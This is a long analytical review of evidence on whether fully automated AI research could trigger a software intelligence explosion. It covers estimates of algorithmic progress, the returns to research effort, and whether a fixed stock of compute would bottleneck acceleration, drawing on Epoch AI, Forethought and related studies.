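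*Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho et al., 2024) gives the most widely cited estimate of algorithmic progress, threefold a year. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) cites annual estimates of 3.5-fold from Cunningham and colleagues and threefold from Epoch AI. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (Machine Intelligence Research Institute, 2025) gives a much higher figure.

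| Source | Rate per year | Range given | What it measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Algorithmic progress in language models* | 3-fold | 1.5 to 64 | Pretraining only, 2012–2023 |
| Whitfill, Snodin and Becker | 3- to 3.5-fold | 2 to 40 | Mostly pretraining, with some gains from later training |
| Ho and colleagues | 6-fold | 1 to 50 | Benchmark performance of leading models |
| Epoch AI | 10-fold | 2 to 50 | One researcher's best guess for all stages of training |
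| MIRI | 16- to 60-fold | | The least compute needed to match a capability, 2023–2025 |

These figures don't all measure the same thing, so the increase down the table is not evidence that progress has been speeding up. The first leaves out reinforcement learning, which has become much more important since 2023. The last follows whichever model reaches a given level most cheaply, so it measures how quickly others can catch up with an existing capability, which distillation makes much easier. A feedback loop at a leading company depends instead on how quickly new methods improve the best models.

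The figures are also not fully independent, because Ho contributed to the threefold, sixfold and tenfold estimates. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* lists two others: a guess of about fourfold from Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and an estimate of about threefold based on the falling price of using openly available models. The price-based estimate reflects the cost of running models, which can fall for different reasons from the cost of training them.

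Small samples can also give absurd results. Epoch AI notes that GPT-5 came out about a month after xAI's Grok 4 and performed similarly with about a fifth of the training compute. A fivefold gain every month would compound to 5^12, or about 244 million, over a year. More careful statistical models rely on assumptions that may be wrong. The threefold estimate assumes that all developers have equally good methods at any one time. Whitfill has argued that this could bias the result in either direction, and that the true growth rate might be as little as a ninth of the estimate. A figure of "several times a year" is reasonable, but the evidence doesn't support much more precision.

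### Gains that appear mainly at large scale

All the rates in the table assume that a better algorithm reduces the compute needed by the same factor in small and huge training runs. Gundlach and colleagues tested this assumption by changing one component of a small language model at a time and measuring how much more compute the model then needed to reach the same loss. Most of the individual improvements reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of two. All the improvements together reduced it by a factor of 7.9, less than the 21.7 obtained by multiplying their individual factors.

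They then compared two designs at different scales. The older design, the LSTM, reads text in order and carries forward a running summary. The Transformer, which Google researchers introduced in 2017 and nearly all large language models now use, can look back directly at any earlier part of the text. At a fairly high loss, the Transformer needed about 1/8 of the LSTM's compute. At a lower loss, which takes a larger training run to reach, it needed 1/29. Extrapolating the trend to 2023 training budgets implies that the Transformer would need about 1/350 of the LSTM's compute.

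The second large gain came from Hoffmann and colleagues' correction to the balance between model size and amount of training text. The correction hardly matters for small runs, but Gundlach and colleagues estimate that it cut the compute needed by a factor of 3.7 at 2023 budgets. They put the total gain between 2012 and 2023 at 3,360-fold, or about 2.1-fold a year, and the two large gains account for 88% of it on a logarithmic scale. For small models trained with around 10^16 operations, the gain over the whole period might have been just 20-fold.

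The measured rate of progress depends on what the newest models are compared with. Mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of their network for each token, need about half the compute of ordinary Transformers at any scale. If developers keep training them in ever larger runs, their advantage over the LSTM grows by 63% a year even without new inventions, while their advantage over the ordinary Transformer stays the same.

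But the experiments were tiny. The largest Transformer had 29 million parameters, about a thousandth as many as the model in the loss example. Epoch AI describes the jump to large budgets as "heroically extrapolating". Gundlach and colleagues also acknowledge that better tuning might have helped the LSTM. *Algorithmic progress in language models* looked for changes in how steeply loss falls with scale and found them negligible, but it relied on published models that differed in many ways at once, which makes such changes hard to detect. The controlled experiments are better evidence that the effect exists, but we can infer much less from them about its size in today's training runs.

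If the effect is large, it could stop the feedback loop. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate this with a deliberately extreme model:

C = min(A, T) × T

Here C is capability, A is the quality of the algorithms, T is training compute, and min(A, T) is the smaller of A and T. Suppose T is 100. Raising A from 10 to 100 raises C from 1,000 to 10,000. Raising A again, to 1,000, doesn't change C, because there isn't enough compute to use the better algorithms. If the developer then doubles T to 200, C rises to 40,000.

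With a fixed stock of chips, capability in this model can never exceed T^2. Once A passed T, further algorithmic discoveries would no longer make the AI researchers more capable, so the condition for acceleration would fail. This would happen even if ideas were still easy to find and r were well above 1.

Past data could also mislead under this model. If A has always been larger than T, then C equals T^2. Someone who measured algorithmic progress in the usual way, by dividing C by T, would get T, so algorithms would appear to improve exactly as fast as compute grew, whatever the researchers had done. Real training compute has grown four- to fivefold a year, which is close to several estimates of algorithmic progress, though that could easily be a coincidence.

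Cunningham and colleagues also offer the reply that researchers may have found algorithms that work best at large scale because growing compute made those algorithms worth finding. A company that expects to have ten times as much compute in two years has little reason to perfect small training runs. If its compute stopped growing, its researchers, human or AI, would look for ways to get more out of what they had, as university laboratories already do.

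Some evidence supports this reply. Patel and Han measured the gains from better data and better recipes in small training runs. If those gains multiply, they come to about 44-fold between 2019 and 2025, or 1.9-fold a year, without any increase in scale. Epoch AI also observed in February 2026 that capabilities had improved over the previous year without much growth in training compute, and thought better data was the more likely explanation. But university researchers have had good reason to improve small runs for more than a decade, and Gundlach and colleagues found modest gains at that scale.

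A company with a fixed stock of chips might therefore make most of its progress through better data and environments, where the evidence for dependence on scale is weakest. Epoch AI thinks it would probably be hard to find many new algorithms that bring large gains without more training compute, since researchers would otherwise have found them already. It accepts that a large enough population of AI researchers might succeed, but those researchers would also need compute for experiments. Josephson reports in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* that the improvements that help most at large scale also take the most compute to find and test.

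## What do past data say about the returns to research effort?

To estimate r, a researcher needs to know how fast a technology improved and how fast the research effort behind it grew. If both grew at steady rates, Jones's law implies that

r = growth rate of A / growth rate of E

These growth rates are logarithmic, so something that triples every year has a growth rate of ln 3, or about 1.1.

### A worked example

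Ho and Whitfill (2025) collected the necessary figures for OpenAI from 2022 to 2025 in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*. The company's staff grew about 2.3-fold a year (a growth rate of 0.85), and its compute spending grew about 3.7-fold (a growth rate of 1.3).

To combine staff and compute into a single measure of effort, they used a standard argument from economics. If an extra dollar spent on chips brought more progress than an extra dollar spent on researchers, a well-run company would move money from researchers to chips until the two were equally productive. At that point, each input's share of the budget equals its elasticity. OpenAI's 2024 budget included $1 billion for research compute and $700 million for salaries, which gives compute a share of 59%. A more careful calculation, which counts only research staff but includes their equity, gives about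 75%. Ho and Whitfill settled on 0.67, so

growth rate of E = 0.67 × 1.3 + 0.33 × 0.85 = 1.15

Research effort therefore grew about 3.2-fold a year. If algorithmic efficiency tripled every year over the same period, r is 1.10 / 1.15, or about 0.96, just below the threshold of 1 at which fully automated research would speed up.

Cunningham and colleagues get an r of 1 from rougher figures. They assume that staff, experimental compute and algorithmic efficiency each tripled every year, so the budget shares don't affect the result. They leave out the inference compute used to run AI systems as researchers, because its share of spending was probably small. That share may not stay small, and they quote OpenAI's July 2026 statement that the share of its research compute going to internal coding inference had grown 100-fold in six months.

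Estimates of the returns to research effort depend heavily on the assumed rate of algorithmic progress. This table holds the growth of OpenAI's research effort at 3.2-fold a year and varies only the growth of efficiency.

| Growth of efficiency per year | Where the rate comes from | r |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5-fold | Cost of matching GPT-2's pretraining loss | 0.80 |
| 3-fold | Most widely cited estimate for pretraining | 0.96 |
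| 6-fold | Benchmark scores of leading models | 1.56 |
| 10-fold | Epoch AI's best guess for all stages of training | 2.00 |

So published rates of progress, with no change to the model or to the figures for effort, put r anywhere from 0.8 to 2.

The division also relies on steady progress. If progress has been speeding up, research effort must have grown faster than needed to offset the increasing difficulty of ideas, and the division underestimates r. For example, suppose that effort and efficiency both triple each year, but the growth rate of efficiency is rising by 20% a year. If beta is 0.5, the true r is about 1.33, while the division gives 1. Ho and Whitfill assume a constant rate but call the evidence for it quite weak, and they note that reasoning models might have marked an acceleration.

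### Fitting the whole law

With a detailed record of effort and progress, researchers can drop the assumption of steady growth and find the lambda and beta that best fit the record. If effort suddenly doubles, the stock of known methods hardly changes at first, so researchers can estimate lambda from the immediate change in the pace of discovery. Beta takes longer to estimate because its effect is a gradual decline in the progress that a given amount of effort brings.

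Two average growth rates are not enough to estimate lambda and beta separately, because a lambda of 0.5 with a beta of 0.25 fits them as well as a lambda of 2 with a beta of 1. This helps to explain the strange lambda of 1.40 in the example of a tenfold speed-up. Ho and Whitfill agree that exponents above 1 are unrealistic, but hope that the data can still determine the ratio of lambda to beta. If they are right, the data provide some evidence about whether progress would accelerate, but very little about how quickly.

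### Chips and the whole economy

The best-known estimates of r come from outside AI. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones and colleagues, 2020) compared progress with research effort in the whole American economy and in narrower fields such as computer chips, agriculture and medicine. It measured effort as spending on research and development, which, as Chan and colleagues note, covers equipment as well as people. Across these fields, keeping the same rate of progress took more and more research.

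The returns to research effort have been much higher for chips than for the economy as a whole. The chip data in "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" are the source of the Moore's Law example, in which a lambda of 1 and a beta of about 0.2 give an r of 5. At that value, doubling all the research ever done on chips makes them 32 times as dense. For the whole economy, Epoch AI reports that the paper found an r of about 0.32, and Epoch's own replication gave 0.25. With an r of 0.32, doubling all the research ever done raises the economy's productivity by only about 25%.

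Part of this gap comes from the choice of units. Halving the width of a transistor lets four fit in the space of one, so if Bloom and colleagues had measured how narrow transistors were instead of how densely they were packed, the r for chips would have been 2.5. An r above 1 is therefore not remarkable in itself. The threshold matters only when A measures something that enlarges the research workforce in the same proportion, which chip density did not do.

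### Chess engines and other software

Software is a closer comparison. *Estimating Idea Production* (Ege Erdil, Tamay Besiroglu and Anson Ho, 2024) surveys the statistical methods for estimating r and applies them to several kinds of software. According to Epoch AI's summary, the best data came from Stockfish, one of the strongest chess programs.

The developers of Stockfish, an open-source chess engine, estimate how much each improvement raises its Elo rating, the standard measure of playing strength. More computing time also raises the rating by a known amount, so Erdil and colleagues could convert each improvement into the additional computing time that would have had the same effect. They measured research effort by the number of tests the project ran on proposed changes.

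The estimate of r for chess engines is 0.83, with a standard error of 0.15. If the errors are normally distributed, there is about a one in eight chance that the true value is above 1. Epoch AI describes the result as weak evidence against self-sustaining acceleration, "if AI R&D is anything like" work on chess engines.

The chess estimate has two advantages over the others. It comes from a continuous record of progress, and it measures output by a program's efficiency when it runs, the kind that best fits the theory. But the number of tests depends on computing power as much as on thinking. It might rise because the developers had more ideas, or because they had more machines and tested weaker ideas. It is also unclear whether there is as much left to discover about a mature chess program as about a language model.

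For four other kinds of software, the researchers had only an average rate of progress over several years, which they paired with the number of people publishing in the field. They estimated lambda and beta using Bayesian inference, which starts with a broad range of plausible values and gives more weight to the combinations that match the data. Because there was only one progress figure for each field, nobody could check whether the model fitted. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, lists the central results.

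| Field | Measure of effort | Central estimate of r |
|---|---|---|
| Chess engine (Stockfish) | Tests of proposed changes | 0.8 |
| Linear programming (finding the best plan under constraints) | Publishing authors | 1.1 |
| Computer vision | Publishing authors | 1.4 |
| Reinforcement learning | Publishing authors | 1.6 |
| Boolean satisfiability (solving logic puzzles) | Publishing authors | 3.5 |

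All four estimates based on author counts are above 1, but none is statistically distinguishable from 1. For computer vision, the 90% range runs from 0.8 to 2.4. Epoch AI puts more weight on the chess result because its data are better. It concludes that returns above 1 are very plausible in software, but that the data aren't strong evidence for acceleration from software alone.

### Three fields of AI research

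Ho and Whitfill used the same Bayesian method for computer vision and reinforcement learning and added language models, the field that matters most here. They measured effort by the number of papers published in each field. Chan and colleagues report that the central estimates range from 1.2 to 1.9, with the highest for language models.

| Field | 90% interval for r |
|---|---|
| Computer vision | 0.727 to 2.094 |
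| Reinforcement learning | 0.380 to 2.708 |
| Language models | 1.069 to 3.212 |

(Chan and colleagues print the intervals without labels. The last must belong to language models, because Ho and Whitfill describe that interval as lying above 1. The other two labels follow the order in which they discuss the fields, and could be the wrong way round.)

Given the model and the starting assumptions, r has a 90% probability of lying inside its interval. Two of the intervals include 1, so the data for those fields are compatible with either acceleration or a slowdown, though the two need not be equally likely. The width of the computer vision interval suggests that roughly 75% to 85% of the probability lies above 1.

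The intervals reflect uncertainty within a model that treats the number of papers as a good measure of research effort. If it isn't, the true uncertainty is much larger. The interval for language models looks more decisive, with less than a 5% chance that r is below 1, but the OpenAI calculation, by the same two researchers and for the same technology, gives an r of 0.96, which is outside that interval.

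### Counting the effort

The estimate of r uses only growth rates, so it would be correct if papers always accounted for the same fraction of research effort, however small. It is wrong when measured effort grows faster or more slowly than actual effort.

For language models, an r of 1.9 and a tripling of efficiency each year imply that effort grew only about 1.8-fold a year, compared with 3.2-fold at OpenAI. Either measure of effort could be inaccurate. A paper count misses much of the work of training large models, as well as findings that companies don't publish. OpenAI's staff and spending exclude outside researchers whose ideas the company uses. Ho and Whitfill expect that university research has grown more slowly than research at the big companies, so including it would lower the estimated growth rate of effort and raise r.

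It's unclear how much outside work should count as research effort. Ideas from universities might be less useful to a company like OpenAI because nobody has tested them at its scale. Progress in one field can also help another. For example, transformers contain "residual connections", which let information skip past layers of the network, an idea that draws heavily on computer vision research. But counting every vision paper as research on language models would include thousands that had nothing to do with language models.

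### The contribution of growing compute

Counting only people can overstate r when compute is growing too. In the OpenAI figures, dividing the growth of efficiency by the growth of staff gives an r of 1.29. Including compute in research effort lowers r to 0.96, which moves the estimate from above the threshold to below it.

Chan and colleagues note that growing training compute may also have raised r, because some gains appear mainly in large training runs. Forethought adds that each increase in scale may have made new, easy improvements available, which nobody had looked for because nobody had been able to train models that large. With a fixed stock of chips, researchers would have to keep searching at the same scale, and ideas might get harder to find much faster than in the past.

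Even a perfect estimate of r for staff and compute together would not directly show whether AI researchers would accelerate progress, because automation adds labour while the compute for experiments stays fixed. If labour has an elasticity of one-third, as in the OpenAI example, doubling the AI workforce raises research effort by 26%. Progress then accelerates only if r exceeds 3.

Ho and Whitfill express the same condition by dividing their estimates by three. This lowers the range of central estimates from 1.2 to 1.9 down to 0.4 to 0.63, so all of them are below 1, and the top of the interval for language models falls to 1.07. On this calculation, the historical data are quite strong evidence against acceleration from extra AI labour alone.

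The calculation assumes that better algorithms don't reduce the compute needed for experiments. Forethought argues that they should, since a lab that needs half the compute to train a test model can test twice as many ideas on the same chips. If the compute needed for every useful experiment fell in proportion to gains in algorithmic efficiency, there would be no reason to divide by three. We can't tell from the historical estimates which assumption is closer to the truth.

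### Improvements that the estimates miss

Other omissions could make estimates of r too low. Most estimates of algorithmic progress cover pretraining, but developers also improve models through later training, better prompts and scaffolding (software that lets a model use tools or divide up a task). Forethought cites an analysis in which individual improvements of this kind often helped as much as increasing training compute more than fivefold, though only in particular domains. It thinks these gains, and others that multiply the gains from pretraining, might raise r by a factor of up to two. It also thinks that measuring efficiency misses much of the value of new abilities, and that accounting for this might raise r by up to another factor of two.

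Forethought starts from estimates mostly between 1 and 2 and arrives at a best guess of about 1 to 4. It then lowers this to about 0.5 to 2 to account for a fixed stock of hardware. The geometric midpoint of that range is 1. Forethought still considers a software-driven explosion at least "decently likely" if AI systems come to do all AI research and nobody intervenes, but it stresses that it can't be confident either way.

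These adjustments are educated guesses, and the upward ones need care. Later training and scaffolding also take research effort, so if the count of authors leaves out the people who work on them, including the gains from that work makes r too high. Forethought itself warns against counting the same gain twice. A developer can use more efficient training to build a cheaper model or a more capable one, but can't put the whole gain towards both.

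Some of the evidence is weak. In another of Forethought's comparisons, the median efficiency gain on large problems across many families of algorithms was 28% a year, while American programming jobs and computer science degrees grew by very roughly 7% a year. That would make r about 4. But most programmers do not invent algorithms, and the number who do might have grown at a quite different rate. Forethought recommends taking this figure with "an especially large grain of salt".

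### Cheaper to train or cheaper to run?

The estimates for computer vision and language models use training efficiency, but the theory requires inference efficiency, and Forethought explains how the two could differ. Suppose a new method lets a model half the size perform as well as the old one. Running the smaller model takes half the compute. If developers keep training text in proportion to model size, it also needs about half as much text, so training takes about a quarter of the compute. The method has then doubled inference efficiency once and training efficiency twice.

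If all progress took this form, r for inference efficiency would be half of r for training efficiency, and the central estimate for language models would fall from 1.9 to about 0.95. But some methods, such as distillation and quantization (storing a model's numbers less precisely), make a model more efficient to run without making the original more efficient to train. Forethought guesses that the two kinds of efficiency have grown at similar rates overall.

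Judging by prices, inference efficiency may have grown faster. Chan and colleagues cite research that found the price of running a model with a given level of ability fell 9-fold to 900-fold a year, depending on the ability. Cheaper hardware explains part of the fall, so these figures put only a loose upper limit on the contribution of software. Nobody has paired them with a good measure of the research effort that went specifically into making models cheaper to run.

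### Experiments that could narrow the range

Ho and Whitfill think researchers have already learned most of what they can from existing records. They think experiments would now be more informative, and they propose three.

One proposed experiment would measure how much software progress comes from better data. Patel and Han have since run a small-scale version, in which data contributed more than training recipes. Ho and Whitfill say that if data plays a large role, a software-driven explosion could be less likely. But they note that AI systems could filter data, check answers and build training environments. AI could then speed up its own progress by improving data instead of algorithms.

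In another experiment, a laboratory would randomly give some researchers more compute than others and compare how much progress they make. Without random assignment, the teams with the most funding may also have the best people. If teams with twice the compute made 1.5 times as much progress, the elasticity of discovery to research compute would be about 0.58. This result could replace the argument from budget shares, which assumes that companies already know how productive each input is.

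The remaining proposal is to test whether algorithms that work in small training runs also work in large ones. If they usually do, researchers can find improvements in small runs, and the shortage of compute matters less. Gundlach and colleagues ran a test of this kind when they compared the Transformer with the LSTM, but they used very small models. A test at the scale of the leading models would require a training run that only a few companies can afford.

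Cunningham and colleagues suggest some cheaper options. A company could vary the amount of AI labour instead of human labour, or ask its research managers how much faster they would progress with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both. Suppose a manager answered 1.2, 1.5 and 1.8 times as fast, respectively. The elasticities would be about 0.26 for researchers and 0.58 for compute, and lambda, the elasticity for both together, would be about 0.85. These answers would only be opinions, but outsiders currently have no better evidence.

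*An apple picking model for AI R&D* is more pessimistic about what near-term experiments can show. It argues that today's AI systems can't carry out the whole research process, so any trial that adds more of them will find diminishing returns, even if returns would not diminish for later systems that could do all of it. This is a serious problem for trials that use AI labour, but it matters much less for experiments on data or on whether algorithms work at larger scales, because those study the technology rather than the researcher.

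Short trials can also measure only one of the two parameters in r. That parameter is lambda, which is how the pace of discovery responds to more people or more compute today. Estimating beta takes years of records. Stockfish has such records because its developers log the size of every improvement and the tests that went into finding it. An AI company that kept a similar log, with the staff time and compute behind each improvement, could estimate both parameters.

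## Would a shortage of computing power stop automated research from speeding up?

Researchers usually have to train a model to find out whether a new training method works. If AI systems took over AI research, a developer could have thousands of times as many ideas but no more chips to test them on. Progress might still accelerate if the extra thinking could make up for the shortage of compute.

### What developers spend on experiments

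Epoch AI's estimate that only about 10% of OpenAI's research compute went to final training runs in 2024 covers a single company. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, checked whether this share was unusual. They used filings from two smaller Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, which disclosed their research compute spending when they went public in January 2026. Denain and Wu took the totals from those filings and estimated the cost of the final runs from each company's published models. Final runs made up about 23% of the total at MiniMax and 12% at Z.ai, although both companies spent less than a twentieth as much as OpenAI.

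These estimates are rough. MiniMax's share drops to about 12% without its Hailuo video models, whose training cost is very uncertain. Not all of the remaining compute went to experiments, since companies also use it to generate training data. But the pattern holds for at least one developer that measured its own compute use. *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (Morrison, 2026) found that experiments, failed runs and other development work took 82% of the compute used for Olmo 3, a family of language models from the Allen Institute for AI.

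Cancelling its final training runs wouldn't give a developer much more compute for experiments. If 90% of its research compute already goes to other work, redirecting the remaining 10% would increase the compute for that work by only a ninth.

The spending shows that extra compute is worth a lot to researchers at today's ratio of people to chips. We can infer little from it about a laboratory with a thousand times as much labour and the same number of chips.

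### When labour grows and compute does not

Economists often describe how two inputs combine with a production function that has a constant elasticity of substitution:

E = [a × K^((sigma − 1)/sigma) + (1 − a) × L^((sigma − 1)/sigma)]^(sigma/(sigma − 1))

E is research effort, K is compute for experiments, L is the labour of human and AI researchers, and a is the weight on compute. Sigma, the elasticity of substitution, measures how easily one input replaces the other. If K and L are both set to 1 today, E is also 1, and a is today's elasticity of research effort with respect to compute. When sigma is 1, the formula becomes K^a × L^(1 − a), the form used in the earlier OpenAI calculation that divided r by three.

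The table shows research effort when compute stays at 1 and the two inputs have equal weights.

| Sigma | Labour up 10-fold | Labour up 1,000-fold | Labour up 100,000-fold | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.83 | 2.8 | 10 | 20 | 32 |
| 1 | 3.2 | 32 | 316 | None |
| 2 | 4.3 | 266 | 25,000 | None |

With a sigma of 0.5, the exponents are all −1, so a 1,000-fold increase in labour raises effort to 1/(0.5 + 0.5/1,000), or just under 2. The labour term is now close to zero, but the compute term is still 0.5, so adding more labour can't raise effort above 2. With a sigma of 2, the same increase raises effort to (0.5 + 0.5 × √1,000)², or 266, because labour can largely substitute for compute.

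In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) worked out what this means for the feedback loop when AI systems can fully replace human researchers. If sigma is above 1, progress accelerates whenever r exceeds 1, as in the simple model. If sigma is exactly 1, r has to exceed 1 divided by labour's elasticity, as in the OpenAI calculation. If sigma is below 1, explosive growth is impossible unless ideas get easier to find as methods accumulate. Whitfill and Wu consider that exception fairly implausible, because a fixed number of human researchers could then have produced explosive growth on their own.

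When sigma is below 1, the r needed to keep research accelerating rises as AI labour multiplies. If labour's elasticity starts at one-third, r must exceed 3 at first. After a tenfold increase in labour, r would have to exceed about 4 if sigma is 0.83, and 21 if sigma is 0.5. The pace of research could still jump when the AI labour first arrived, but research would be unlikely to keep accelerating for long.

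Labour's share may be even lower than one-third. That figure is the midpoint of a range whose top, 41%, assumes that OpenAI spent only $1 billion on research compute in 2024. Epoch AI's estimate implies that it spent about $4.5 billion on compute outside its final training runs. If all of that counts as research compute, the same $700 million in salaries gives labour a share of only 13%, and r would have to exceed about 7 even with a sigma of 1.

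### Estimating sigma from prices

Chips have become much cheaper relative to researchers, and Whitfill and Wu used the way developers responded to estimate sigma. A company that wants a given amount of research at the lowest cost will use more compute per employee as compute gets cheaper, according to

ln(K / H) = sigma × ln(w / p) + constant

where H is the number of employees, w is the wage and p is the price of compute. If wages rise by 1% relative to the price of compute, compute per employee rises by sigma percent.

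They collected figures for DeepMind from 2014 to 2024, OpenAI from 2016 to 2024, Anthropic from 2022 to 2024, and the Chinese developer DeepSeek from 2023 to 2024. The headcounts came from a business database and include staff who do no research. They took wages from DeepMind's and OpenAI's financial statements where they could, and otherwise from job adverts and salary websites. Compute prices came from rental rates for the chips each company was probably using at the time.

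They had no yearly record of research compute, so they divided estimates of each company's training compute by three. They took this ratio from a news report about OpenAI's spending in 2024 and applied it to every company in every year.

The baseline estimate of sigma is 2.58, with a standard error of 0.34. Taken at face value, this estimate implies that labour can easily replace compute and that a shortage of chips would not stop self-sustaining acceleration.

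Whitfill and Wu then replaced compute with the number of experiments a company could run at close to the scale of its largest models, which is research compute divided by training compute. If small tests reveal little about a large training run, useful experiments have to grow along with the frontier models. With this change, the estimate of sigma falls to −0.10, with a standard error of 0.18. The model doesn't allow negative values, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and a sigma of zero would mean that extra labour achieves nothing without extra experiments.

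### Why the answer flips

The same behaviour can support both conclusions. In a hypothetical example, compute becomes 10 times cheaper relative to wages over some years. A company responds by using 100 times as much research compute per employee, and its frontier training runs also become 100 times as large.

A tenfold fall in the price of compute led to a hundredfold rise in use per employee, so sigma measured in raw compute is ln 100 / ln 10, or 2. But a frontier-scale experiment now needs 100 times the compute at a tenth of the price, so it costs 10 times as much relative to wages. The company still runs the same number of these experiments per employee, so sigma measured in frontier-scale experiments is 0.

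We can't tell from the price data which definition is right. But Whitfill and Wu point out that if the baseline were correct, accounting for the size of training runs should not have changed the estimate. This counts against the baseline, though it doesn't establish the alternative, because both could be wrong.

The assumed ratio is a particular problem for the second estimate. If research compute is always a third of training compute, every company can run exactly a third of a frontier-scale experiment each year. The number of experiments never varies, so we can't tell from the data how companies adjusted it when prices changed. Whitfill and Wu acknowledge that the estimate "could be badly wrong" for this reason.

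The ratio is also doubtful. Epoch AI finds it unclear what the reported split between "training" and "research" compute means, and its estimate for OpenAI implies that the company spent about nine dollars on other research compute for every dollar on final runs. An error in the ratio would affect sigma only if the error changed over the years.

The regressions use 27 observations, one per company per year, though the years listed add up to 25. DeepMind accounts for 11 of the 27. Because compute grew and its price fell over most of the period, the observations provide much less independent information than 27 separate experiments would.

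Whitfill and Wu report that their checks gave qualitatively similar results. This is fair for the frontier version, where every estimate is close to zero or negative, but the baseline estimate is much less stable. Using only the years from 2020 lowers it to 1.49, with a standard error of 0.67. Calculating compute prices differently lowers it to 0.89, which is below the threshold of 1, but not by a statistically significant amount. Cunningham and colleagues call the findings inconclusive, which seems right.

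### Does an experiment get cheaper as algorithms improve?

Chan and colleagues describe the evidence on compute as mixed. They think the limited data rule out a software-driven explosion if experiments must grow in proportion to frontier training runs, but they consider it unclear whether experiments must grow that way.

Researchers can already use small runs to predict some results of large ones. For example, the scaling laws that relate loss to compute came from training many models much smaller than the ones those laws helped researchers plan. But if the most important algorithms show their advantage only in large runs, as Josephson and others suspect, researchers would miss them in small experiments.

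For the feedback loop to overcome a shortage of computing power, researchers would have to keep learning from smaller and smaller fractions of a frontier run. If they can learn what they need from runs a thousandth the size of the final one, they get a thousand times as many experiments, but that number stays fixed while AI labour multiplies.

Better algorithms might help, depending on what researchers need to test. Suppose a laboratory has enough compute for 100 test runs a month, and a new method halves the compute needed to train a model of any given ability. The laboratory can now train 200 of the same test models a month. But its next frontier model will also be more capable. If the test models have to become more capable too for the tests to be useful, each one needs as much compute as before, and the laboratory can still run only 100. For this reason, Chan and colleagues note, algorithmic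 progress doesn't remove the bottleneck in Whitfill and Wu's frontier version.

How much algorithmic efficiency reduces the compute needed per experiment may matter more than sigma. If doubling algorithmic efficiency (A) halves the compute per experiment, it doubles both the AI workforce and the number of experiments. Research effort then doubles whatever the value of sigma, because the production function has constant returns to scale, and the condition for acceleration is again r above 1. If the number of experiments rises only with the square root of A and sigma is below 1, experiments eventually limit research effort, and r must exceed 2 for research to accelerate. If the number of experiments doesn't rise at all, a sigma below 1 again puts a hard ceiling on research effort.

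A developer could pause efforts to make its models more capable and use every efficiency gain to run more AI researchers and more experiments on models of the same ability. This would produce something like Ord's "efficiency explosion", and the developer could later use the improved methods to build a more capable model. It would again be uncertain whether methods developed on the earlier models would work on the more capable one.

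Cheaper experiments would also change the baseline estimate. If algorithms in the invented example had become 10 times as efficient over the same years, effective compute would have become 100 times cheaper, and the company would have used 1,000 times as much of it per employee. Sigma would be ln 1,000 / ln 100, or 1.5 instead of 2.

### Davidson's reply

In Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Tom Davidson responds to sceptics who take their value of sigma from other industries. One study of American manufacturing found a sigma of about 0.7 between labour and capital. With equal weights, that value would limit AI progress to about six times its present pace, even with unlimited AI researchers. Across the economic estimates Davidson considers, the ceiling ranges from about 2 to 100 times the present pace.

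He gives several reasons to distrust these figures. They typically come from settings where the ratio of labour to capital varied by only about a factor of two, while an automated laboratory might increase labour by many orders of magnitude. Estimates over longer periods also tend to be higher, perhaps because companies need time to reorganise around an input that has become plentiful. That might take a factory years, but he thinks fast AI researchers could do it in days or weeks.

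Manufacturing estimates also measure the effect of adding workers, whereas automated researchers might become cleverer as well as more numerous. Davidson cites a survey in which eight AI researchers guessed how much faster progress would be if every researcher at a company were as good as its best one. The median answer was six times. Better researchers might choose more informative experiments, stop failing runs early, or find ways to test ideas on much smaller models. But the survey is weak evidence because it had only eight respondents and their guesses were about differences between humans.

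A study of current AI agents gives this argument limited support. *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* (2026) reran eight research projects by OpenAI's Codex agent on much more powerful chips, and the average score from an automated reviewer fell from 4.51 to 4.26. The study concluded that poor experiment design, not a lack of compute, was holding the agent back. Better judgement would help agents like this a lot, but compute could then become the constraint.

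Davidson's historical argument is harder for sceptics to answer. Over the past decade, the largest training runs grew much faster than the world's supply of AI compute, so the world had enough compute for fewer near-frontier experiments. If those experiments were the bottleneck, algorithmic progress should have slowed, and he sees no sign that it did. This is a serious problem for the strict frontier version. But researchers had more compute in absolute terms almost every year, so the argument doesn't show what would happen with a fixed stock of chips.

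Forethought's best guess is that sigma lies between 0.83 and 1, partly because Davidson finds it implausible that progress would be capped below 10 times the present pace. He bases this on conversations with AI researchers and on thinking through what unlimited labour could do, such as optimising every piece of software the laboratory uses. He expects a shortage of compute to make little difference early in an explosion and perhaps a lot later on.

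At a sigma of 0.83, the lower end of Davidson's range, a 1,000-fold increase in labour raises research effort 10-fold, compared with 32-fold at a sigma of 1, so the compute bottleneck removes about two-thirds of the gain. Davidson gives labour and compute equal weights. If compute has a weight of two-thirds, as in the OpenAI calculation, the ceiling on research effort at a sigma of 0.83 falls from 32 times its starting level to about 8 times, which is below the level he finds plausible.

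He very tentatively puts the chance of a software intelligence explosion at 10% to 40%, after allowing for compute bottlenecks. He defines such an explosion as a 100,000-fold increase in effective training compute in less than a year without more hardware. A smaller acceleration could be considerably more likely.

### What a randomised trial would show

Existing records of AI agents, even detailed ones, can't show how much compute matters. *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026) compared 312 runs in which the same agent and model attempted research tasks several times. Runs that used more of their compute budget scored higher, with a correlation of 0.55. But an agent may continue for longer when its search is going well, so success could be causing it to use more compute.

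A developer could avoid this problem by allocating compute at random. Ho and Whitfill proposed a trial that varies only compute, which would measure compute's elasticity at today's mix of inputs. To estimate sigma, the developer would also have to vary labour, for example by giving some teams ten times as much AI labour as others. The table shows how much a team's research effort would rise if its compute doubled, again with equal weights.

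| Sigma | Team with ordinary labour | Team with ten times the labour |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 33% | 83% |
| 1 | 41% | 41% |
| 2 | 46% | 21% |

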